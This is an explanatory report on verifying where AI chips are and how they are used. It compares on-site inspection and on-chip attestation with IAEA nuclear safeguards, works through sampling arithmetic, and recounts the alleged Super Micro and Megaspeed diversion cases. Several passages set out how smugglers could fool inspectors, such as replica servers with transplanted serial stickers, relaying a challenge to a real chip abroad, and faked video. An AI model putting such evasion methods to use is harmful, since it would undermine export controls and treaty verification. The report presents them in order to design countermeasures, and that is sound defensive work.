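# Using on-chip features and internet connections alongside on-site inspection to verify AI hardware

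## How does an AI chip differ from nuclear material as a thing to be verified?

Verifying AI hardware means checking where the processors that train and run AI are and what their holders use them for. The United States restricts exports of its most powerful AI chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the restrictions, wants to know whether chips stay with the buyers it approved. Researchers have also drafted agreements under which rival states would limit some kinds of AI development, and a state that signed one would want evidence that the others were complying.

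Much of the thinking about verifying AI hardware starts from nuclear safeguards. For decades, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have checked that declared nuclear material stays in peaceful use. An AI regime could copy many of their methods, including declarations, inventories, seals and visits. Unlike uranium, an AI chip is a working computer that can hold a secret key, run a program and send a message abroad, so the regime could also use the chips themselves for verification. A hybrid regime would combine on-site inspections, in which people count, identify and examine hardware where it stands, with remote checks, which test a chip over a network with no inspector present. Each method would cover what the other misses.

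### Chips, servers and data centers

An AI chip is a processor, such as an Nvidia data-center GPU, built to train or run large AI models. Training sets the billions of numbers inside a model by passing large amounts of data through it. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and the same chip can do either.

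AI chips are installed in servers, commonly eight to a machine, together with ordinary processors, memory and network links. The servers stand in racks in a data center, the building or campus that supplies them with power and cooling. To train a large model, engineers split one calculation across thousands of chips, which exchange results continually. Each chip carries firmware, low-level software that controls how the hardware starts and behaves. Firmware runs before anything the owner loads, so most schemes for making a chip report on itself begin there.

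The operator, which may be a cloud company, a laboratory or a ministry, holds the chips and has to submit to the checks. The verifier, which may be a government, an international body, a chip maker or an accredited auditor, wants evidence. How much the verifier can ask for depends on the setting. A government that licenses exports can make cooperation a condition of the sale. In an agreement between rival states, the operator may be the other state itself, with its own intelligence service and chip engineers to help it cheat.

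### Where the chips are, and what they compute

Suppose a cloud company has bought 8,000 chips. A verifier may want to know whether the chips are still in the building named on the license or have been diverted, meaning moved to an unauthorized place or user. The verifier may also want to know whether the company has used them to train a model larger than the rules allow, and knowing where the chips are doesn't settle that. Export enforcement mostly concerns location and ownership, while most proposed treaties would also require verifying use.

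*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments first find existing chips and track new ones from the factory, and then, as a separate task, monitor what the chips do. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for a halt to the development of AI much smarter than people, and its draft agreement is written for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. For comparison, the paper cites an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost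 about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a real training run, around 40 percent of its rated speed. Sixteen of them would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. A hoard just under the chip limit is therefore nearly useless for prohibited training, and verification outside monitored data centers mainly requires finding the large hoards. Inside a monitored data center, locating the chips is not enough, because ten thousand H100s would cross the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about three days without one leaving its rack.

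### How nuclear safeguards work

A state under safeguards declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors check the declaration by material accounting. For a given period, they take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with a measured closing stock. At plants that handle material in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas, the two figures never agree exactly because every measurement has some error, so analysts have to judge whether the gap is larger than the errors can explain. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes routine evaluations of this kind for every bulk plant with more than one "significant quantity" of material, roughly enough to make a first bomb.

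Measuring everything at every visit would take too long, so inspectors rely on seals and cameras between visits. An inspector measures a container once and seals it, then checks the seal on the next visit instead of measuring again. Safeguards staff call this unbroken chain of evidence "continuity of knowledge", and it is easily lost. An article from Georgia Tech, a US university, gives the example of North Korea, which expelled inspectors in 2009. Outsiders have since had to rely on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data.

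Uranium's enrichment, the percentage of it that is the isotope uranium-235, is a physical property. It is about 0.7 percent in natural uranium, 3 to 5 percent in fuel for most power reactors, and around 90 percent in weapons material. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a characteristic energy, so an inspector with a detector can estimate a sample's enrichment without using the plant's records. The United States recently gave the IAEA an instrument that works unattended at enrichment plants and determines both the enrichment and the mass of uranium-235 in each cylinder. Because uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, uranium enriched in secret ten years ago is still enriched today. Inspectors also wipe dust from surfaces in the plant to look for particles that may point to undeclared work, and the IAEA's laboratories are developing ways to date those particles.

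The nuclear safeguards system is good but incomplete. The IAEA drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards in 2024. In 75 of those states, it could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. In most of the others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

### What an inspector cannot measure in a chip

Chips are easier to count than uranium because they are separate objects. An inspector can count them without measurement error, and nobody can combine two into one or take a little from each. This makes it easier to verify where chips are, although the inspector must still confirm that each object is the chip its label names.

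It is much harder to verify how a chip has been used than how nuclear material has been used. A finished computation leaves no trace in the chip that would show an inspector what was computed. The chip's working data sits in memory that the next job overwrites and that loses its contents when the power goes off. If one of two identical chips spent March training a prohibited model while the other forecast the weather, an inspector could not tell them apart in April with any instrument. Signs of aging, and the counts of hardware errors that some chips keep, can at best suggest that a chip has been used heavily, not what it was used for. Better evidence lies outside the chip, in saved models, job logs and electricity records, but the operator holds nearly all of it and can delete a log or copy a model to a pocket-sized drive.

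The lack of a trace matters more because misuse can be quick. The IAEA decides how often to inspect by estimating how long a state would need to complete each possible route to weapons material. It sorts the routes into bands by duration, the shortest being up to two years, and checks the shorter routes more often and more intensively. A data center that already has the chips needs no new plant or conversion. Its operator only has to load a different program, and by the arithmetic above, a large site could exceed Scher and colleagues' limit within a week. The operator could also stop the job when inspectors reached the gate. Visits a few months apart can work well for material that has to go through several industrial steps, but they would almost always miss this kind of misuse.

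### What a chip can do that uranium cannot

Against these weaknesses stand four abilities, and the case for remote checks rests on them.

A chip's maker can store a secret key in a part of the chip called the root of trust, and the chip can use that key to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can then tell which chip signed. This is the basis of attestation, in which a chip signs a statement that proves its identity and reports which firmware and settings it runs. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, have to identify material with tags and seals attached from outside.

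Unlike nuclear material, an AI chip can also run a reporting program. The circuits that do the operator's work, or a small processor beside them, could record how heavily the chip is being used or which other chips it exchanges data with. Nobody can recover a computation afterwards, so a record made while it runs is the natural substitute for measuring uranium enrichment.

Makers can update a chip's firmware after sale, which may close a security hole or add a report that nobody thought of when the chip left the factory. Uranium can't be updated this way, so better verification has to come from better instruments.

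Finally, a chip can respond to queries over a network, so a verifier can check it more often than inspectors can visit a nuclear site. The IAEA spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023 across 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations, an average of about ten and a half days per site, although it concentrated its effort on sensitive plants. A server could query every enrolled chip in a data center each hour, at a cost that hardly rises with the number of chips.

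Chips on sale today can hold keys and sign statements, but controls that would check or restrict what a chip computes, under rules agreed between states, are still largely a research task. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) also treats these controls as something to be developed. It sketches a hypothetical US government project to build AI that equals people at all cognitive tasks, with a separate team to develop verification technology, including regulatory controls embedded in chips.

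### Remote monitoring is already routine in nuclear safeguards

Verification of nuclear material, like that of AI chips, can combine on-site inspection with remote monitoring. The IAEA has collected data remotely for years. Cameras, radiation sensors and electronic seals at a plant record without an inspector present, and the results are sent to the agency's headquarters in Vienna or to a regional office, a process it calls remote data transmission. According to the IAEA, inspectors no longer have to travel to collect the data, and staff notice early when an instrument begins to fail. The agency also reports that its digital cameras, electronic seals and unattended monitors worked more than 99.9 percent of the time in the year to June 2025.

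The agency's yearly summaries for 2019, 2022 and 2023 show remote monitoring and field work side by side.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities monitored remotely | 140 | 159 | 165 |
| Surveillance cameras maintained | 1,425 | 1,414 | 1,376 |
| Seals verified | 25,900 | 25,600 | 26,000 |
| In-field verifications | 2,953 | 2,975 | 3,136 |
| Days in the field | 13,140 | 14,066 | 14,302 |

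Between 2019 and 2023, the number of remotely monitored facilities rose by 18 percent, and days in the field rose by 9 percent. The IAEA's *Annual Report 2024* records more than 3,150 in-field verification activities that year at more than 1,380 facilities and locations. The quantity of material under safeguards has also been growing, so we cannot work out from these figures how many visits remote monitoring saved. But they suggest that the IAEA's experience does not support the idea that a network connection would make inspectors redundant.

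Unlike nuclear material, an AI chip could report on itself. The IAEA monitors uranium with separate instruments, such as cameras that it chooses, tests and seals so that the plant's operator can't open them undetected. National authorities supply some of these cameras under joint-use arrangements, which limits their independence, but they are still separate from the uranium. A self-reporting chip would be designed by a company to be useful to its buyer, and the party under suspicion would hold it throughout its working life.

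### Silence and reprogramming

A chip without power or a connection does not respond to a remote check. The verifier cannot tell from this whether the operator has shipped the chip abroad, put it in storage, lost it to a fault or unplugged a cable. Uranium emits gamma rays without electricity, and its owner can shield them but cannot turn them off. A remote check can therefore give good evidence that a chip is present and working, but almost none about a chip that does not respond and none about chips that nobody enrolled.

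Sensors at nuclear plants can also stop reporting, and continuity of knowledge then depends on access, as two recent cases show. In Ukraine, where the war has impeded inspectors, the IAEA says that remote data collection, unattended monitors, cameras and seals have played a vital part in maintaining continuity of knowledge. In Iran, that continuity was lost. The IAEA (2026) told its Board of Governors in June that it had gone almost a year without access to the declared facilities affected by the military attacks of June 2025, and could no longer account continuously for the material there.

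The Iranian case also shows a difference between uranium and chips. If inspectors regain access to that uranium, they can weigh it, measure its enrichment and compare the result with the last good inventory. Even if some were missing, they could still measure what they found. An inspector who returned to a data center after a year could count and identify the chips to re-establish their location, but mostly could not find out what they had computed during that year.

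The other weakness is that chips can be reprogrammed. They are built to run whatever their holder loads, so a reporting program on the same machine can be trusted only as long as the firmware keeps the operator from altering it, and firmware, like other software, has bugs. An operator who took control of the reporting program could make it send reassuring figures while the chip did something else. People can also deceive a radiation detector, by swapping drums of nuclear material or adding shielding, but they have to tamper with each drum physically, whereas a single firmware flaw may be exploitable on every chip of the same model. Because chips can be updated after sale, whoever controls the updates can also repair the reporting program or disable it.

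### Why most proposals use both

Inspectors alone would get an accurate inventory but learn very little about what the chips had done between visits. Remote checks could collect replies from the chips during that time, but on their own they would not show whether the operator had unplugged or altered some of the hardware, or never declared it. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, most proposals combine them, though in different roles.

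Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied how verification worked under nuclear treaties and asked whether similar methods could support rules on large-scale AI training. The two cases have much in common. Both involve rules that bind companies as well as governments, secrets to protect, well-resourced adversaries, and nationwide inventories of goods with innocent uses. Baker concentrates on mechanisms built into the chips and concludes that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than ones that nuclear treaties overcame. Inspectors would still be needed, because someone presumably has to confirm that the mechanisms are there and that nobody has tampered with them. Baker roughly estimates that direct inspection costs would be similar to or lower than those states already accept for nuclear nonproliferation.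 However, the estimate predates much of the recent building of AI data centers, and Baker also expected states to accept less expense for AI, which was then a fairly low security priority.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would give inspectors continuing physical access to chips from the outset, because they think reliable checks on use probably require it. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips. Once those worked, inspectors could come less often, and operators could use more of their chips for permitted purposes, because the controls could distinguish more finely between uses. The chips' reports would then replace some inspections, whereas in Baker's scheme inspectors visit to make sure the reports can be trusted.

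## What can inspectors establish on site, and how can they be deceived?

In an on-site inspection, inspectors check the chips in a building against a list. BIS has long made such visits for many kinds of exported goods, and it calls those made after delivery post-shipment verifications. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe step by step how inspectors would check AI chips. They were looking for checks that BIS could introduce within about a year, but an international body's inspectors would have to do much the same things.

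### From the paperwork to the report

Before the visit, the operator sends in its export license, a statement of what it will use the chips for, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and its shipping and receiving logs. It also gives the names and credentials of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors use these documents to work out what they should find and where.

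An operator that has secretly sold 400 of its 8,000 chips can leave them off its inventory, and inspectors will then find every listed chip in its place. They therefore need a second list that the operator does not control. BIS has license applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these add up everything ever shipped to a buyer and do not show what the buyer holds now. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, but Data Center Validated End Users, which are operators that BIS approves in advance, must keep them and also report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could extend this duty to other operators.

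On site, the inspectors first count racks and servers. The company with 8,000 chips would have 1,000 eight-chip servers in perhaps 250 racks, drawing around 10 megawatts at full load. Two people could count them in a morning. Even without a good list, a rough count can expose a large fraud. If a company has bought far more chips than its building could hold or power, the rest are probably somewhere else.

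Next, the inspectors check serial numbers on a random sample of chips. They should draw the sample from the list and ask to see those chips, because a sample picked from the racks cannot reveal missing chips. Picking some chips from the racks and looking them up on the list is also worthwhile, because it can reveal undeclared chips. The inspectors should draw the sample from the list after they arrive, so that the operator has no time to bring in missing chips. An operator with several sites might truck the same servers from one to the next ahead of the inspectors. Nuclear inspectors call this borrowing, and one way to counter it is to inspect the sites at the same time.

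Cooling hardware usually hides a chip's serial number once the chip is installed, so someone may have to shut the server down, slide it out and open it to read the number. Reading the label on the server's case or having the server's software list its chips is quicker, but anyone can move a label, and the operator controls the software.

The inspectors photograph what they have checked, with the time and location embedded in each image, and take screenshots of the matching inventory records. In their report, they list the serial numbers of the chips they verified, the total number verified, any discrepancies, and the operator's explanations, and they recommend whether to investigate further. BIS could use the report when a license comes up for renewal, and the next inspectors could start from it.

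### How many chips to check

Nobody needs to examine all 8,000 chips. Suppose that a share *p* of the chips on the list is missing or fake, and that an inspector who examines a fake recognizes it with probability *q*. Each chip in the sample then exposes the fraud with probability *pq* and fails to expose it with probability 1 − *pq*. The fraud survives a sample of *n* chips only if every one of them fails to expose it, so

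probability of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the chips are fake and the inspector checks a sample of 60 and always recognizes a fake, the chance of finding at least one is about 95 percent. If the inspector recognizes only one fake in five, that chance falls to about 45 percent.

| Share missing or fake (*p*) | Chance of recognizing one (*q*) | Detection with 60 chips | Sample needed for 95% |
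|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 95% | about 60 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 45% | about 300 |
| 1% | 1 | 45% | about 300 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 11% | about 1,500 |

The number of chips inspectors need to check barely depends on the size of the site. Checking 60 chips works about as well at a site with 80,000 chips as at one with 8,000, as long as the sample is a small part of the whole. Small thefts are much harder to catch, and reliably detecting a loss of 1 percent takes five times as many checks as detecting a loss of 5 percent. At a site with 8,000 chips, 1 percent is 80 chips, worth about $2.5 million at 2025 prices.

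The formula treats each chip as a separate draw, but smugglers move whole servers, so the eight chips in a server are usually all present or all gone. An inspector who opened eight servers and checked all 64 chips inside would in effect have made only eight draws, and would catch a 5 percent diversion about a third of the time. Checking one chip in each of 60 servers would raise that chance to 95 percent.

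The other complication concerns *q*. If all the fakes come from the same workshop, an inspector who can't tell the first from a real chip probably can't tell the others either. If there is a one in five chance that the inspector's method works on these fakes at all, the chance of detecting them cannot exceed 20 percent however many chips the inspector examines, because a larger sample only makes it more likely that the sample includes a fake.

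### Replica servers in a warehouse

Federal prosecutors in New York allege that a group diverting AI servers to China used fake machines to deceive inspectors. In March 2026, they charged three men associated with Super Micro Computer, a US company that builds AI servers, with conspiring to divert the servers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and passed itself off as their end user. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators had servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. They allegedly staged thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas, for inspections at the places where the buyer was supposedly storing its purchases.

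The dummies were allegedly used twice, first for an audit by the manufacturer's own compliance staff in August 2025 and later for an inspection by the Commerce Department, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, dates to December. Before the second visit, one of the defendants and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attached them to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the indictment, add that a defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The Justice Department described this as an attempt to pass the inspection and did not say whether it worked.

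Much of this is still only alleged. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea does not prove every detail of the indictment, least of all the allegations against his two co-defendants. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, has pleaded not guilty and that Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former sales manager, has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says that its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

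If the allegations are right, *p* at those warehouses was close to 1, so detection depended on *q* and the sample size hardly mattered. An inspector who compared stickers with a list would have had almost no chance of detecting the deception, since the stickers were presumably moved to make the numbers match. According to the summary of the indictment, Chang also arranged for a "friendly" auditor, helped manage access during audits, and helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-center space for its purchases.

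Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should check the people who meet them against the names and credentials submitted beforehand, look for signs that someone has moved a sticker, and handle the equipment to see whether it works. These steps would all raise *q*, but we can only guess by how much, because nobody has published a trial in which inspectors try to tell replica servers from real ones.

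### When the operator will not open the boxes

An operator that can keep inspectors away from the hardware does not need replicas to deceive them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described such a case to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. Nvidia had tried to inspect shipments of its chips to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company. The chips arrived inside computers that often stayed in boxes for weeks or months. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, Huang said that Nvidia got the impression "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", and that its general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Nvidia cut off Megaspeed in June 2025, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026).

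The US Commerce Department also opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and made an on-site check with the Singaporean authorities in June, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Megaspeed says that it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Megaspeed's account and Huang's may both be true, because Huang was speaking of Nvidia's inspections, not the government's. Huang also said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. The Justice Department is still investigating.

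If the operator decides which boxes the inspectors may open, the sample is no longer random, and the formula above no longer applies. Finding sixty good chips in boxes that the operator picked shows little about the other chips. Refusing access is suspicious, but an honest operator may also refuse, for example to protect a customer's secrets. A regime that relies on inspections should therefore settle in advance what the consequences of a refusal will be.

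Nvidia's sanction was to stop selling to Megaspeed, but Megaspeed may have kept getting its chips. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Bloomberg found $787 million of imports after the cutoff. Most large chip makers sell partly through server builders, distributors and resellers, so a buyer may still be able to get chips after the maker stops selling to it. A condition in a government license would bind more of the sellers.

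Remote checks could not have replaced a look inside the boxes, since a chip cannot respond to them until someone installs it.

### What arms control learned from counting

Governments have counted each other's weapons in this way for decades. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, required each side to give every missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier. The two sides exchanged lists twice a year, and each could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts told inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

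Avellar and Grunewald propose the same method for chips, with a declaration, serial numbers and random selection, but chips are very different from missiles and bombers. Under New START, each side had several hundred missiles and bombers at known bases, many of them visible to satellites, and a single undeclared missile would have been a serious violation. There are millions of AI chips, they are bought and sold commercially, and a van can carry several servers. Eighteen visits a year would cover only a small fraction of them. New START also depended on access, and the two sides suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them.

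Avellar and Grunewald write that the IAEA's early safeguards relied heavily on mechanical inspections of particular facilities, and that this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to consider everything it knew about a state when deciding what to inspect. Similarly, finding 8,000 declared chips in good order at a declared site doesn't tell an inspector whether there are more in an undeclared warehouse across town. Inspectors would need sales records, customs data, tips and intelligence to find that warehouse.

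### Cost, access and the months between visits

Inspections take a lot of skilled labor. If checking one chip properly takes ten minutes, a sample of 60 takes ten hours and a sample of 300 takes fifty, not counting travel, document review and writing the report. The IAEA has a staff and budget built around such work, but BIS does not. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS's budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated, and they doubt that the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would fully close the gap. They would reserve on-site inspections for high-risk exports.

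They also suggest that private auditors could do much of the work if BIS accredited them, although no accreditation system exists yet. Using private auditors would solve the staffing problem more easily than the problem of trust. The alleged "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case illustrates why the company under inspection should not choose its own auditor.

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as invasive, their highest grade for access. Inspectors walk among machines that may hold customers' data, and they see how the operator has laid out its network, which a competitor or a foreign intelligence service would like to know. Opening a server may also interrupt a running job. When the site is abroad, US officials usually need the host government to cooperate, as Singapore did in June 2025. Covers like those on the warheads might help, since an inspector who only needs a serial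 number doesn't need to see the cabling.

Even a perfect inspection can only establish what is on site that day. If inspectors come once a year, chips that leave at a random moment will have been gone for six months, on average, before the next visit, and an operator who knows the schedule can stretch that to nearly a year. Prosecutors allege in the Super Micro indictment that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China in a few weeks, between late April and mid-May 2025. That was about three months before the company's August audit and about seven months before the Commerce Department's inspection. Unannounced visits make the risk harder for a smuggler to manage, but they don't recover chips that have already left.

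### Cameras and return requests

Avellar and Grunewald consider three cheaper ways to check where chips are without sending anyone. In the first, the operator installs fixed cameras and the verifier watches remotely, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants and United Nations inspectors did at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. In the second, a data center employee carries a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions. In the third, the verifier names a chip by its serial number and the operator has to send it in.

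| Method | Already in use? | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Fixed-camera video inspection | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Auditor-directed video walkthrough | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |

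Avellar and Grunewald based these ratings on their own judgment, not on tests. "High" means state-linked buyers, shell companies and smuggling brokers would all struggle to evade the method, while "medium" means a sophisticated actor could get around it. The high rating for on-site inspection seems right only if inspectors check more than the stickers on the hardware.

Video can be faked, because software can now generate a convincing live scene. Avellar and Grunewald suggest cameras that sign their footage with a secret key, encrypted streams that the auditor controls, and cameras placed so that each is in view of another. During a walkthrough, the auditor can make sudden requests, such as asking the employee to hold up a code or open a certain rack. For fixed installations, Avellar and Grunewald also mention a system from nuclear verification that combines cameras with laser scanners, so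 that a cheat would have to fool both at once.

All these measures help to show that the picture is real and live, but not that the server in it is real. A replica with the right sticker is at least as convincing on a screen as in a warehouse, and the auditor can't lift it. In the formula, video makes a larger *n* practical and probably lowers *q*.

In a return request, the operator instead sends the chip to the verifier. It would have 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where trained staff would examine it and send it back. Because the verifier would examine the chip on its own premises, *q* could be close to 1. The deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country, but a flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler who could quickly get the right chip might bring it back in time. Requiring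 a known courier, as Avellar and Grunewald propose, makes this harder, but the smuggler could still carry the chip across the border before handing it over. Asking for many chips at once would help more.

It would also cost more. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden on operators would be light because data centers already replace broken chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing center that found a replacement rate of about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, the company with 8,000 chips would replace about 36 a year, but BIS would have to recall about 60 in one request to catch a 5 percent diversion there with 95 percent confidence. The burden is light only if BIS spreads its requests over many operators, and it would then learn about diversion across the market but rather little about any one company. BIS would also need a central registry of chips and owners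 from which to draw its sample, and secure storage and trained staff at its posts abroad. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

### Making the chip identify itself

The best way to detect a replica server is to switch it on. In a warehouse full of non-working dummies, the first server an inspector plugged in would have exposed the deception. A more careful smuggler would mix in some real machines, but if nine in ten servers were dummies, an inspector who tested two at random would still have a 99% chance of finding at least one dummy.

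Working lights and fans don't show that a chip is genuine, because a smuggler could put cheap working parts in an expensive case. The inspector needs the chip to prove its identity by signing a fresh random number with its secret key. A replica has no such key, and an older or cheaper chip has the wrong one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a quick screen, then confirming with this test, which takes more time and equipment. An inspector might read 300 stickers and then have 60 of those chips sign, each in a different server. The 60 signatures alone would give the 95 percent in the first row of the table, without anyone having to judge whether a sticker looks right.

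In a running data center, this means interrupting some jobs for a few minutes. It is harder in a warehouse, because an eight-chip server needs more power than an ordinary wall socket provides, and some newer systems also need liquid cooling. The inspectors would have to bring a test bench or have the operator take the chosen servers to one. The inspectors should choose the servers before they are moved and watch them all the way to the bench.

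A smuggler could also use a replica with a hidden network connection to pass the inspector's random number to the real chip in another country and send back a genuine signature. The inspector therefore has to cut the server off from every network, including wireless ones, before requesting a signature.

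## How does a chip prove its identity over a network?

An on-site inspector can unplug a server's network cables before requesting a signature from the chip, but a remote verifier must rely on messages alone. It can do this using attestation, which Nvidia sells as part of "confidential computing", a set of features that hide a customer's data from the company running the server. Customers use attestation to check a rented machine before trusting it with secrets.

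### The steps of a check

Attestation begins at the factory, where Nvidia fuses a secret, or private, key into each chip. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the chip never exposes this key to software, firmware or the server around it. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.

When the chip starts, its root of trust checks that Nvidia has signed the firmware and refuses to load it otherwise. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a company white paper, adds that the hardware then blocks changes to the firmware until the next restart. The chip also takes measurements of its firmware and settings. Each measurement is a hash, a short number that changes completely if one character of the original changes.

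A user of Nvidia's developer forum sets out most of the remaining steps in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*:

1. The verifier generates a fresh random number and sends it to the operator's server.
2. The server's driver, the software through which other programs use the chip, passes the number on.
3. The chip signs the random number together with its measurements, and the driver returns this report with the chip's certificate.
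4. The verifier confirms that the certificate comes from Nvidia and that Nvidia has not revoked it, then uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each release of its firmware and driver.

The operator's software carries the messages in both directions. It can block or delay them, but it can't alter the report without making the signature invalid.

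The random number stops the operator from recording one good reply, shipping the chip abroad and playing back the recording whenever the verifier asks, because the recording would contain an old number. The operator also can't prepare a reply to every possible number in advance, since a 256-bit number, a common length, has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A valid reply therefore shows that something holding the chip's private key produced it after the verifier asked.

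Nvidia's customers typically run this check once, when a job starts. A verifier who wants to know whether a chip is still in service has to keep repeating it.

### Which chips support it, and what they report

Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists three generations of chips with confidential computing and attestation: Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200), Blackwell and Rubin. The A100, from the generation before Hopper, has only partial support. Support also varies between services. For example, Nvidia's monitoring service for data centers runs attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin but not on Hopper. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) points out that many rented GPUs, especially consumer and workstation models, offer users no attestation.

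Nvidia is extending the method beyond single chips. Its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers network cards and switches. A company talk at the CC Summit (2026) discussed checking a whole rack of Vera Rubin hardware as one system, with dozens of GPUs, processors and switches.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier learns after software checks a chip's report. The verifier learns the chip's model and unique identifier, its driver and startup firmware versions, and the status of its certificates. It also learns whether the random number and the measurements match, whether the chip started in its secure mode, and whether its debugging functions are on. The version numbers are useful because old firmware with a known flaw still carries a valid Nvidia signature. A verifier can reject such a version and require the operator to update.

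### What a valid report does not show

None of those entries gives the chip's location. A chip in Shenzhen signs exactly as it would in Singapore, and the operator can forward messages between the two. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research on a related problem, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The researchers tested seven ways of tying attestation to a network connection, and none prevented a relay in which the customer verified a genuine server but unknowingly encrypted data for a different machine. To learn where a chip is, the verifier needs another check, such as a limit on how long the reply may take.

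The report also does not identify the chip's owner. The unique identifier is only a number, and a verifier needs sales records or a registry to connect it with a company. The measurements do not change if the company sells the chip.

The report also doesn't show whether the workload is permitted. Its measurements cover the chip's firmware and driver, which may be the same whatever the chip is computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the server's main processor can add a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. The verifier can then tell which software started, but still has to know what that software does and what data the operator feeds it.

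A chip can also fail the check without having been tampered with. In an advisory about Hopper chips, Nvidia describes a repair that permanently switches off faulty memory channels. The repair changes the chip's measurements, and older drivers don't recognize the new values, so an honest operator's chip fails attestation. The verifier should treat a failure as a reason to ask questions or send an inspector, not as proof of tampering.

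### The operator has the chip in its hands

Confidential computing protects customers against the company that runs the server, mainly against software attacks. Export enforcement and arms control need protection against a company or state that has the chip for years and may want it to give a false report. Nertney and Mandakolathur say Nvidia's design addresses "basic physical attacks" but put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope.

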